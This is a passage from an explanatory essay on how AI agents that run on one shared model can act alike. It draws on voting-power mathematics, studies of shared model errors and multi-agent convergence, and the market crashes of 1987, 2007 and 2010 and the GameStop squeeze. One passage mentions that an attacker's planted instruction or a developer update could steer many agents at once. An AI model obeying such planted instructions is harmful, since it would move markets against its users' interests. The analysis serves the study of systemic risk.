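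#### How much of the 2.0 is measured

Kohli checked the formula by simulating 1,500 agents over 4,000 periods and got 1.98, where the formula gave 2.01. This confirms the algebra, but the simulation can't show whether the inputs are correct.

Of the three, *H* comes from real market shares, and the choice of market measure has little effect on the effective number. Replacing Statcounter's *H* of 0.66 with 0.34, the minimum from Similarweb's traffic data, raises the effective number only from 2.0 to 2.5. Menlo Ventures' latest enterprise spending shares, with an *H* of about 0.41, give 2.4.

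The value of ρₓ is also a measurement, taken from Ross and colleagues' study of seven language models in trading scenarios. It is the ratio of the floor to a single model's variance. Some pairs of those models came from the same developer, so the ratio is not purely a comparison between providers.

Kohli gives no source for *h* = 0.4, and elsewhere in the paper he varies it from 0.2 to 0.9. The table gives the effective number at different values of *h*, keeping ρₓ at 0.48.

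| Personalisation share | One provider | Consumer market (*H* = 0.66) | Enterprise market, 2026 (*H* = 0.41) | Unlimited equal providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 21 |

The effective number of independent members depends most on *h*, the input without a source. Raising *h* from 0.2 to 0.9 multiplies the effective number by eight, while moving from one provider to unlimited providers only roughly doubles it. The exact figure of 2.0 changes with these inputs, but the conclusion that the crowd has few independent members holds for every entry in the table, since even 21 is tiny compared with a million.

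The proposition also leaves out one part of Kohli's full model. His agents all see the same recent returns and expect them to continue. He sets the standard deviation of this shared part of their view at half that of the rest. Including it raises the correlation to about 0.6 and lowers the effective number to about 1.7.

### A bloc of 1,000 among a million voters

If most of a crowd chooses at random, a small group that acts together can have far more influence than its size suggests. Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and geneticist, worked out the mathematics for voting in 1946. Suppose a million people vote yes or no, and 1,000 of them always vote together while the rest toss coins. The gap between yes and no votes among the coin-tossers has a standard deviation of about 1,000. The bloc loses only if the coin-tossers go against it by more than 1,000 votes, which happens about 16% of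 the time, so 0.1% of the electorate gets the result it wants about 84% of the time.

The 84% includes votes that the bloc would have won anyway. A voter with no influence would be on the winning side half the time. The bloc decides the result when the other voters split by fewer than 1,000 in either direction, which happens about 68% of the time. A bloc of 2,000 would win about 98% of votes, and a bloc of 100 only 54%.

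Likewise, in the trading example, a thousand agents acting on one instruction have $100,000 between them, as much as the typical net order of a million independent agents. Those thousand could usually decide whether the crowd as a whole bought or sold.

Forming a bloc reduces everyone else's power. In *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gelman finds that voters who form coalitions gain power while the average power of the electorate falls. In Penrose's example, a lone voter among a million coin-tossers has about a 1 in 1,250 chance of deciding the result. If the bloc's 1,000 members settle their position by majority vote, each member's chance rises to about 1 in 58. Each outsider's chance falls by about 40%, and the average chance falls by roughly the same percentage.

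#### When the other voters are not random

Penrose's result assumes that everyone outside the bloc votes at random, which real voters don't do. With a million random voters, a typical result would be about 50.05% to 49.95%. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested this model on American and European elections and rejected it. Under random voting, the chance that one vote decides an election should be inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters. They found that it is roughly inversely proportional to the number of voters, because large electorates produce far fewer close results than random voting would.

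Kirsch's collective bias model allows for this. If the bias on each proposal is equally likely to take any value from unanimous opposition to unanimous support, the correlation between two voters is 1/3, close to the 0.3 in the trading example. The average margin among a million voters is then about 500,000 votes, compared with about 800 when they vote at random. A bloc of 1,000 would change the result on about one proposal in a thousand.

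When votes in the rest of the crowd are correlated, the bloc loses almost all of its influence. An outside bloc would need about 550,000 votes to win 84% of the time against a crowd whose typical margin is 550,000 votes. A group that wanted to move such a crowd would do better to influence whatever the crowd's members have in common.

The election results also suggest that independence is the wrong baseline for judging AI agents. Even without a shared model, people read the same news and copy each other. If human traders already had a correlation of 0.1 and a common model raised it to 0.3, the typical net order would rise about 70%, from $32 million to $55 million. That is a much smaller jump than the one from $100,000, the figure for independent traders.

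### From larger swings to power

Correlation makes large swings more likely in both directions. At ρ = 0.3, the average net order is still zero, so a company could not count on the crowd to push up its share price. The largest possible net order in an hour is also still $100 million, but the crowd gets near that limit more often.

The correlation also doesn't show who chose the direction, if anybody did. The shared coin in the example could stand for a news report, a quirk of the model, an update from the developer or an instruction planted by an attacker, any of which could produce a correlation of 0.3. Kirsch makes the same point about voters, whose collective bias could come from common values, a shared economic interest or one person's influence on the media. His mathematics is the same in each case. In the coin example, only an attacker, or a developer who meant the update to have that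 effect, would be steering the crowd.

Someone can profit from agents acting alike without choosing what they do. A trader who knows in advance that the agents will buy can buy first and sell to them at a higher price. To predict what they will do, it might be enough to run the same model and see what it recommends, which anyone can do if the model is a popular one.

Correlation is also not always harmful. If an asset is worth $120 and its price is $100, every good trader buys, and these highly correlated purchases move the price towards the asset's true value. Ross and colleagues therefore separate this corrective part of each agent's action from the remainder, and apply the variance formula only to the remainder. They can do this because they set the true value in their experiments. An observer of a real market does not know the true value, and so cannot easily separate useful agreement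 from a shared mistake.

Agents can push a price too far even when they are right about the direction. In the basic version of Ross and colleagues' model, the price moves each round by the agents' average action. If that action is half of the gap between price and value, a $20 gap shrinks to $10 and then $5. If it is two and a half times the gap, a price that starts $20 too low is $30 too high after the first round and $45 too low after the second. Agents that respond to the same gap without allowing for each other's actions could make this error together.

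Suppose instead that each agent has a 60% chance of trading in the right direction. If the agents are independent, about 600,000 trade correctly and 400,000 trade wrongly, so the crowd pushes the price the right way with a net $20 million every hour. If they all follow one source that is right 60% of the time, they push with $100 million, correctly in six hours out of ten and wrongly in the other four. The average push is $20 million in the right direction in both cases, but the correlated crowd pushes five times as hard each hour, including the four hours when it is wrong and independent agents would still have pushed the right way.

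## How alike copies of one model behave in different hands

How much a crowd swings depends on how closely its members' actions agree. Little research has measured that agreement for agents that run on the same model but serve different people. Kohli had to assume a value for the personalisation share, the part of an agent's view that comes from its client.

Agents can act alike because of a common cause or because they influence each other. A common cause is something they share, such as the same weights or the same news report, and it can affect a million strangers at once without any contact between them. Mutual influence requires some channel between agents, because each one adjusts its own choice after seeing what others have chosen.

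### What copies share

Copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers a developer sets during training that determine how the model responds to any input. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, lists what else two AI systems can have in common. They may have been trained on the same data, built from the same earlier model, or given the same safety training. They may also run inside the same software, with the same default instructions and search sources.

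Copies of one model share everything on this list except the software, which they share only if their users access the model through the same product. Models from different developers also share some of these things, because their training data overlap.

Ghanem writes about firms that use AI both to build software and to check it. A common standard for independent checking requires separate staff, managers and budgets, but two firms that meet it can still rent the same model and miss the same flaws. Ten million users who have never met could also share a model and miss the same flaws.

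Copies also change together when the developer updates the model. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop in which an agent picks one of eight products. When they replaced a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, purchases shifted substantially between products, and the agent's preference moved from the bottom row of the page to the top. Users could all have started getting different products at the same time, even though their requests had stayed the same.

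### Which differences break correlation

Users give their agents different requests, documents and tools, and the agents build up different memories. Models also choose their words partly at random, which is called sampling. These differences reduce the correlation between agents only if they change what the agents do and vary from one user to the next.

Specific requests effectively make copies of one model behave differently. When Allouah and colleagues asked for a certain brand, colour or maximum price, the newest models they tested almost always complied, so users who name different brands get different products.

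Vague requests leave the choice to the model. When asked only for a good fitness watch, Claude Sonnet 4 picked one particular Fitbit 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked it about 25% of the time. If ten million people made that request through Claude Sonnet 4, about 4.5 million would get the Fitbit, give or take 1,600. Correlation does not measure this kind of constant bias.

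Some biases also persist despite instructions. Allouah and colleagues told agents to ignore a product's position on the page, but the instruction made no significant difference. With Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom row to the top more than tripled its odds of being chosen over any given rival. This bias pushes every copy towards the same product if a shop shows everyone the same page, but towards different products if the shop shuffles the page for each visitor.

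Copies that draw on the same documents or memory may also make the same errors. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) fitted a simple statistical model to the answers of DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, and used it to simulate households deciding how much to spend. The errors averaged out as the population grew if each household misread the economy in its own way. But when whole communities shared a misreading, the error shrank only as the number of communities rose. A million agents that each rely on one of five news sites may therefore have only about five independent views of the news.

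#### Why random sampling helps less than it seems to

Suppose a model makes a mistake on 1% of tasks, and two copies attempt the same task. If each copy's sampling is independent, then

chance that both fail = (average failure rate)² + variance of the failure rate across tasks.

Ghanem uses a more general form of this equation, which goes back to Eckhardt and Lee's work on software reliability. The second term is the important one for copies, because a task that is hard for one copy is hard for all of them.

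Suppose two copies of a model attempt the same tasks. If every task carries the same 1% risk of failure, the copies' failures are uncorrelated, and both fail on 1 task in 10,000. If the model instead fails half the time on 2% of tasks and never on the rest, its average failure rate is still 1%, but both copies fail on 1 task in 200. The correlation between their failures is then about 0.5, even though each copy's result on the risky tasks is as random as a coin flip. If the model always fails on the same 1% of tasks and never on the rest, the correlation is 1.

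### Experiments that vary the user

Very few experiments hold the model fixed and change the person using it. Priest (2026) comes close in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*. He took 1,000 complaints about financial companies from the CFPB's public database and had two language models rewrite each one in 36 styles. The styles suggested writers who differed in age, education, social class and location, and the models were told to keep every fact. Three AI systems then decided whether each complainant should get money, some other remedy or nothing.

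Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, depending on the system. In one of Priest's comparisons, the systems awarded money in about 9% of cases. At that rate, two unrelated decisions would differ about 16% of the time. Changing the facts, for example by adding a documented bank error, affected the decisions 49 to 387 times as much as changing the style.

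Two other models checked a sample of the rewrites for altered facts. One flagged material changes in 3.3% of them and the other in 11.7%, but decisions still varied among the rewrites that neither flagged.

Priest's systems judged the complaints, whereas a user's agent would write one using that user's memory and files. His results still suggest that Kohli's personalisation share varies a lot between tasks. It may be high for a tax appeal, which depends on facts about one house, and low for judging whether a stock is overpriced, where the relevant facts are the same for everyone and users differ mainly in how they ask.

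The evidence on creative requests is disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that models repeat themselves and one another on open-ended questions, sometimes word for word, even when the question is paraphrased. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that the earlier paper's test for similarity is too easy to pass, since between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas also passed it.

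Schaeffer and colleagues accept that answers cluster. When they asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river, though time was one of the least varied of their 12 topics. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, so users who ask for different things may well get them.

However, differences between users may not last. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models writers who adapt to a shared AI system and examines when a personalised system would keep their language diverse. If people's requests come to resemble the model's own writing, they will contribute less variety to how its copies behave.

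### Wrong answers that different models share

Most research on how similarly AI models behave compares different models rather than copies of one. It is still relevant to copies, because they have at least as much in common as two different models do.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analyzed hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

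| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Having the same developer added about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face, after allowing for accuracy and other features. Accuracy mattered more on HELM, where raising one model's accuracy by one standard deviation added more than 5 points for a typical pair.

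Closely related models were far more alike. When both were wrong, two of Meta's Llama models gave the same answer 97% of the time; one appears to be a version of the other's family with vision added. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99.8% of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues know of no public link between them. Products that look separate may therefore be close to copies, which market shares would not show.

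Random guessing is a weak comparison, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If one of three wrong answers was a common misconception, two students who had never met and both answered wrongly would also pick the same one more than a third of the time. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions about whether models agree too much can change drastically with the definition of independence and the choice of models and questions.

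Accurate models often agree simply because they are right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this with an index that is zero when two models agree only as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. The index counts different wrong answers as disagreement, but it does not give the rate at which models share a wrong answer.

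Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each band. Their similarity index rose with accuracy. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. But the researchers assume that independent models would spread their errors evenly over the wrong options, so tempting wrong answers could inflate the index. Ross and colleagues found the same pattern outside multiple-choice tests. The correlation between AI traders rose with capability, and sharing a provider made no significant difference.

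A more recent test gives a higher rate of shared mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote among them was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Using different models can still help a great deal when a person needs only one decision to differ from the rest. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random and 75% if they had all used the same ranking from one model. Some of the 20% were presumably weak candidates whom any competent recruiter would reject.

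### Forty-eight programs written by AI agents

Engineers once hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams write their own versions of a program and taking a majority vote among the outputs. This works best if the teams make different mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea with 27 programmers at two universities, who each wrote a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

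In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations. Each configuration wrote one program from the original 1986 specification. The researchers screened the programs with a 200-case test, then ran the 48 that passed on a million random inputs.

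Twenty-seven of the programs never failed. Two or more of the other 21 failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

Most of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. The specification required the programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a much smaller circle can cover them when they form a long, flat triangle.

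Among the 21 programs that failed, 121 of the 210 possible pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. One group of 16 programs with identical failures would account for 120 of those pairs. Identical failures were modestly more common in pairs from the same agent system (65%) than in pairs from different ones (55%). However, none of the 11 programs written with OpenAI's Codex failed, so some users would have avoided the mistake by choosing that product.

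Majority voting still reduced failures. Across all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, Ron and colleagues found an average of 131 failures per million inputs, compared with 387 for single programs. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of all single-program failures. Voting could not remove the geometry mistake when two of the three programs shared it.

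Knight and Leveson's programmers also made some of the same mistakes without sharing a model, so a difficult or ambiguous task can itself lead to shared mistakes. The new experiment does not show how often one model would repeat a mistake if given the same task twice, because each configuration wrote only one program.

### When agents see each other's choices

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) studied how copies of one model influence each other. In each round, two randomly paired agents each chose one of two words, such as "her" or "his". Both gained points if they matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds, and none knew it belonged to a larger group.

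Running a very large group of language models would cost too much, so the researchers recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each word after every possible history and used those probabilities to simulate the agents. Smaller tests with the real models gave similar results.

In groups of 24, interaction could strengthen a preference that single agents already had or create one where they had none. It could also reverse a preference: single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". The direction also depended on the model. Groups running Qwen or Phi settled on "her" and groups running GPT-4o or Llama settled on "his", although single agents of all four had nearly the same starting preferences.

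Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended with "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and finally 100% as the group grew. A chance early streak for either word can decide the outcome in a small group, but such streaks cancel out in a large one, where a slight bias in how the model responds to its history decides the outcome. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

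The study later appeared in the journal PNAS. Quadir, who wrote the announcement for City St George's, University of London, says the researchers deliberately kept the setting minimal and see groups that mix different models as a next step.

#### The majority force

Agents can also converge without any reward for matching. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026), each agent starts with one of two arbitrary opinions. One agent at a time sees a list of everyone else's current opinions and chooses again.

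The group's average opinion, *m*, is the number of agents that hold the first opinion minus the number that hold the second, divided by the size of the group. It runs from −1 to 1. For nearly all the models tested, the chance that an agent chooses the first opinion closely follows

P(*m*) = ½[tanh(β*m*) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. At β = 0 it ignores the others and flips a coin.

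When opinion is nearly even, agents that choose by this rule move the average opinion from *m* to about β*m*. A small lead therefore shrinks if β is below 1 and grows if β is above 1.

Unanimity requires a stronger force, and the force required grows with the size of the group. Even when everyone agrees, each agent has about an e^(−2β) chance of switching when its turn comes. A group of *N* agents will therefore usually have at least one dissenter unless *N* × e^(−2β) is below 1, which requires β to exceed about half the natural logarithm of *N*. The table applies these formulas to several values of β.

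| Majority force (β) | Chance of joining a 60–40 majority | Long-run majority | Largest group likely to become unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | none | none |
| 1.5 | 65% | 93% | 20 |
| 1.9 | 68% | 97% | 45 |
| 3 | 77% | 99.7% | 400 |
| 5 | 88% | over 99.9% | 22,000 |

The table holds β fixed, but for most models De Marzo and colleagues found that it fell as the group grew. Each model therefore has a critical group size, beyond which unanimity takes impractically long to reach. They estimated this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached agreement at 1,000, the largest group they tried, though all of these models are now old.

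#### Why large groups lose the majority

Itkin argues that the critical size reflects how well an agent can detect a weak majority in a long list, rather than a limit on how many agents can come to agree. When 75% of the list agreed, the models he tested followed the majority at every length. Only narrow majorities became harder to detect as the list grew.

To check this, Itkin gave GPT-4o the totals for each opinion along with the list. Its majority force stopped falling and the limit disappeared. The totals also made the prompt a sentence longer, which could itself have affected the result. He doubts that it did, because GPT-4o also showed no decline in larger groups when he asked it only which opinion was more common. But that result could also mean GPT-4o reads a long list well enough when counting is its whole task. Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, counted perfectly and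 showed no limit even without the totals.

Itkin's limit is looser than De Marzo's, because he asks only whether β stays above 1. He finds no critical size for DeepSeek, whose β stays at about 1.9. By the formulas above, a large group with that β would settle at around 97% agreement and rarely be unanimous. For a market or a public office, 97% of a million agents acting alike would have nearly the same effect as all of them acting alike.

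### Why separate users' agents may not converge this way

An agent that renews one person's insurance does not see a list of what a million other agents have chosen. It also has a task to complete, and one policy may really be better for its user. The majority-force experiment left out such features. As Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, points out, it had no correct answer, no memory, no reward and no differences in what the agents knew. Flint's agents did have memory and a reward, but the reward was for matching, which few users would ask for. (Agents that try to match their copies on purpose, without seeing them, are a different case.)

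Agents working for different users can still influence one another through public totals, such as review counts, bestseller lists and prices. Itkin's test with GPT-4o suggests that an agent may follow a total more easily than a long list of individual choices.

Online shops already display totals of this kind, such as review counts. Allouah and colleagues found that their shopping agents favoured products with more reviews. If agents' purchases lead to more reviews, a product with an early lead could attract more agents and so gain still more reviews. Nobody has shown this happening among real users' agents, and some totals discourage agents instead. A rising price makes a product less attractive, and a long queue at a charger gives an agent a reason to go elsewhere.

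## Correlated trading before AI agents

Some traders buy because a price has risen and sell because it has fallen. Four market episodes between 1987 and 2021 give evidence of what happens when many traders follow a rule like this, hold the same assets or share a belief about one company. In the first three, the traders were pension funds, hedge funds and a mutual fund company, all large institutions but each small relative to the market. The fourth, the surge in GameStop shares, involved hundreds of thousands of people with modest accounts.

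### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

Portfolio insurance was a formula that pension funds and other large investors used to limit their losses. It set a fund's split between shares and cash at each level of the market, so the fund sold shares as prices fell and bought them as prices rose. A typical version called for selling more than 20% of a portfolio after a 10% fall, according to the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which investigated the 1987 crash. Most of these investors sold index futures, contracts whose value follows a basket of shares, because futures were quicker and cheaper to trade than the shares themselves.

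In October 1987, investors had between $60 billion and $90 billion of shares under such formulas, or only 2% to 3% of the American stock market, which was worth a little over $3 trillion.

The decline began on Wednesday 14 October with two pieces of news. The US trade deficit was about $1.5 billion larger than expected, which pushed up interest rates, and members of Congress proposed to end tax benefits for corporate takeovers, which hurt the shares of likely targets. By Friday's close the market was down about 10%. Under their formulas, the funds should by then have sold at least $12 billion, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Traders who understood the formulas could predict the remaining sales. Some sold ahead of the insured funds, hoping to buy back more cheaply, which pushed prices down further.

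On Monday 19 October the insured funds sold about $4 billion in futures and almost $2 billion in shares. One client sold just under $1.1 billion of shares in 13 batches. Financial History (2018) identifies the client as General Motors' pension fund, for which Wells Fargo placed the orders. The New York Stock Exchange relied on dealers called specialists to keep trading orderly, and that morning they had at most $3 billion to buy with. The Dow Jones index fell 22.6% that day.

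The task force described an "illusion of liquidity". Each fund had chosen its strategy on the assumption that it could sell quickly without moving the price much. That would have been true if only one fund had sold, but they all sold together.

On Tuesday the Federal Reserve promised to supply the financial system with cash, and prices jumped at the opening. But insured funds kept selling, and futures fell 27% between 10:00 and 12:15. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange then suspended futures trading, which cut most of the insured funds off from the market, and the Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes. When futures trading resumed soon after 1:00, the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. Large companies finally turned the market by announcing buybacks of their own shares, which totaled over $6 billion by the evening.

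The futures halt is the closest thing in the episode to an experiment, because it removed the insured sellers and then let them return. But it doesn't isolate their effect, because the halt also hid a very low futures price that had been frightening investors and left buyers with only the shares themselves to buy.

Analysts disagreed from the start about how much of the crash to blame on the formulas. In the bibliography *October 19*, Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) commissioner Grundfest (1988) likened the conflicting analyses to *Rashomon*, the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one crime. The *Final Report* (1988) of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's own inquiry attributed part of the apparent gap between futures and share prices to trading delays and late reporting. London's index was down 10% by midday on Monday, and insured funds made less than a tenth of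 that day's sales on the New York Stock Exchange. But they accounted for over 40% of futures trading, excluding the futures exchange's own floor traders. The formulas probably didn't start the fall, but they made it larger.

### Similar holdings in August 2007

The insured funds followed formulas that vendors had sold them. The quantitative hedge funds that lost heavily in the week of 6 August 2007 had arrived at similar portfolios through their models, without a common formula.

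These funds bought shares that their models rated as cheap and bet against shares rated as expensive, so that gains and losses from a general rise or fall in the market would roughly cancel out. When a fund closes these positions, it sells the cheap shares and buys back the expensive ones. Other funds with the same positions then lose money on both sides, even if the market hardly moves.

Borrowing spreads those losses from one fund to another. Suppose a fund has $10 million of its own and borrows enough to hold $80 million of shares. If the shares fall by 2%, it loses $1.6 million and has $8.4 million left. To get back to $8 of shares for every $1 of its own money, it must sell $11.2 million worth, a seventh of what it still holds. Those sales lower the price further, so other funds that hold the same shares lose money too.

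In *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) proposed that the losses began when one or more large portfolios had to sell quickly, perhaps because a lender demanded more collateral. In the version published in 2011, they tested the idea by simulating portfolios built on five common ways of ranking shares. They found signs that funds had been selling since July, with a 45-minute burst on 1 August and a longer one on 6 August from the market's opening until 1:00 p.m.

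They also simulated a simple market maker, a trader who offers both to buy and to sell and earns the difference in price. It lost money in the week of 6 August and made money before and after. They infer that real market makers pulled their capital out from 8 August, leaving fewer traders to buy what the funds were selling. The withdrawal was temporary, and prices returned to their usual pattern even though funds kept reducing these positions until the end of the year.

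Khandani and Lo worked from simulated portfolios and market data, so they could only infer who sold first and how much. If they are right, traders can act alike without sharing a rule or knowing about each other, as long as they hold the same assets and have to sell when they lose money.

### The Flash Crash of May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, when worries about Greek government debt had already pulled American share prices down, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarizes the official account by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes, while an earlier sale by the same company had taken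 more than five hours to reach 75,000 contracts.

Trading volume is a poor guide to how much selling a market can absorb. If two firms pass the same 1,000 contracts back and forth ten times in a minute, they add 10,000 to the volume, and a program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume sells 900 more, although nobody has bought anything to keep. Something similar happened on a larger scale when high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds and added only about 200 to their holdings. Offers to buy shrank to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price fell more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

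An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading for five seconds. Buyers came back and the price began to recover. The fund company's program, the largest seller, kept selling until about 2:51 while prices rose, so the pause seems to have worked by giving buyers time to return.

Many trading firms' systems had shut off automatically when prices moved too far, and some shares had almost no buyers left. Over 20,000 trades, which the exchanges later cancelled, went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at one cent. Many came from small investors' orders, including stop-loss orders, which are in effect a household version of portfolio insurance: standing instructions to sell if a price falls below a set level.

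The Chicago Mercantile Exchange objected to the official account, pointing out that the program's 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while it ran (quoted in the blog Misunderstood Finance, 2010). But a program set to follow 9% of volume will stay near 9% however much damage it does, and much of that volume was the same contracts being traded repeatedly. Net figures are more useful. Between 2:32 and 2:45, traders who wanted to reduce their holdings sold about 80,000 contracts, including 35,000 sold by the program, and those who wanted to increase theirs bought about 50,000. Without the program, and with everything else unchanged, buying would have slightly exceeded selling.

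The same figures show that other sellers supplied more than half of the 80,000 contracts. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit", because buyers were already scarce before the program started. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, found from account-level records that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last few contracts at each price just ahead of slower traders. In 2015, US authorities charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing large orders he intended to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to spoofing.

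### When selling feeds on itself

In each of these episodes, an event prompted many traders to act in the same direction, and too few others took the other side. Their trading then prompted more selling, because it lowered prices in 1987, caused losses in 2007 and raised volume in 2010.

A simple calculation shows how these conditions work together. Let *k* be the sales that a 1% fall in price prompts, divided by the sales that it takes to lower the price by 1%. A first fall of 1% then causes a second fall of *k*%, which causes a third of *k*²%, and so on. If *k* is below 1, the falls add up to

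total fall = first fall / (1 − *k*).

If *k* is 1 or more, the selling doesn't die out until something changes.

Portfolio insurance gives a value for the first part of *k*. Selling 20% of a portfolio after a 10% fall in the market means selling about 2% for each 1% fall, or $1.2 billion on $60 billion. The table is based on two illustrative assumptions, that $2.4 billion of sales lowers the market by 1% and that bad news causes an initial fall of 4%.

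| Shares under the formula | *k* | Total fall |
|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | 0.125 | 4.6% |
| $60 billion | 0.5 | 8% |
| $90 billion | 0.75 | 16% |
| $120 billion | 1 | no limit |

The amount under portfolio insurance more than quadrupled during 1987, which moved the market from near the first row to near the second or third. No fund had to change its formula for this to happen. In Stories.Finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, a former member of the task force's staff says the problem was that vendors sold the idea to too many investors. A limit on the size of each fund would not have prevented this.

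The second part of *k* can change within minutes. Offers to buy S&P 500 futures fell from nearly $6 billion on the morning of the Flash Crash to $58 million at the bottom, so a sale that would hardly have moved the price that morning could move it sharply by mid-afternoon. Correlation also changes, although the variance formula uses a fixed number for it. A falling price can create correlation by giving otherwise unrelated traders the same reason to sell.

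The calculation also helps to explain why such different remedies worked. Suspending futures trading in 1987 reduced the amount of selling that a falling price could trigger. With the share buybacks, and with the return of buyers after the five-second pause in 2010, it took more selling to move the price.

### GameStop in January 2021

The hedge funds and pension funds in the earlier episodes each controlled millions or billions of dollars, whereas the buyers of shares in GameStop, an American chain of video game shops, were small investors. SEC staff found that the number of accounts trading its shares on a given day rose from fewer than 10,000 at the beginning of January 2021 to almost 900,000 late in the month, according to Fox Business' *SEC says GameStop meme stock frenzy fueled by ‘investor sentiment’*. The share price went from $39 to $347 in a week, the Daily Herald reports. Many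 of the buyers were new to investing. A survey cited by House Financial Services Committee staff, who investigated the episode, found that about a third of people who had opened their first investment account in 2020 had $500 or less in it.

GameStop was an unusual target because many professional investors had sold it short, meaning they had borrowed shares and sold them, planning to buy them back later at a lower price. Fortune (2021) reports that short positions were around 100% of the company's shares throughout 2020. This is possible because a borrowed share can be sold and then borrowed again from its new owner. If the price rises, short sellers lose money, and some have to buy shares to close their positions, which raises the price further. Traders call this a short squeeze. It works like the forced selling of 2007, except that it pushes prices up instead of down.

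In mid-January, news that the investor Ryan Cohen was joining GameStop's board drew wide attention, and buying accelerated. People on the Reddit forum WallStreetBets had been openly discussing a short squeeze, and each price rise brought more publicity and more buyers.

At their peak, GameStop shares held by customers of Robinhood, a popular trading app, were worth $2.6 billion, but much of that value came from the rise in price rather than from money the customers had put in. At $347 each, the holdings amounted to about 7.5 million shares, which would have cost about $290 million at $39, though many customers paid more than that. Ten million AI agents with monthly budgets of $20 would have a similar sum, $200 million a month. That is trivial for the whole stock market, but it may be enough to move one small company's share price if everybody picks the same company. Several hedge funds also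 bought GameStop, so small investors did not raise its price alone.

#### The dispute over the squeeze

In their October report, SEC staff (2021) found that short sellers' purchases had probably raised GameStop's share price at times but were a small part of all buying. They concluded that positive sentiment had sustained the rise over several weeks. S&P Global's data on borrowed shares support these findings. The number on loan fell by 19 million between 22 and 28 January, a tiny fraction of the shares traded.

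As in the Flash Crash, a small share of trading volume is weak evidence of a small effect. Day traders added to GameStop's volume but not to net demand, because they sold the shares they bought. Short sellers closing their positions added to both, because they bought shares without reselling them.

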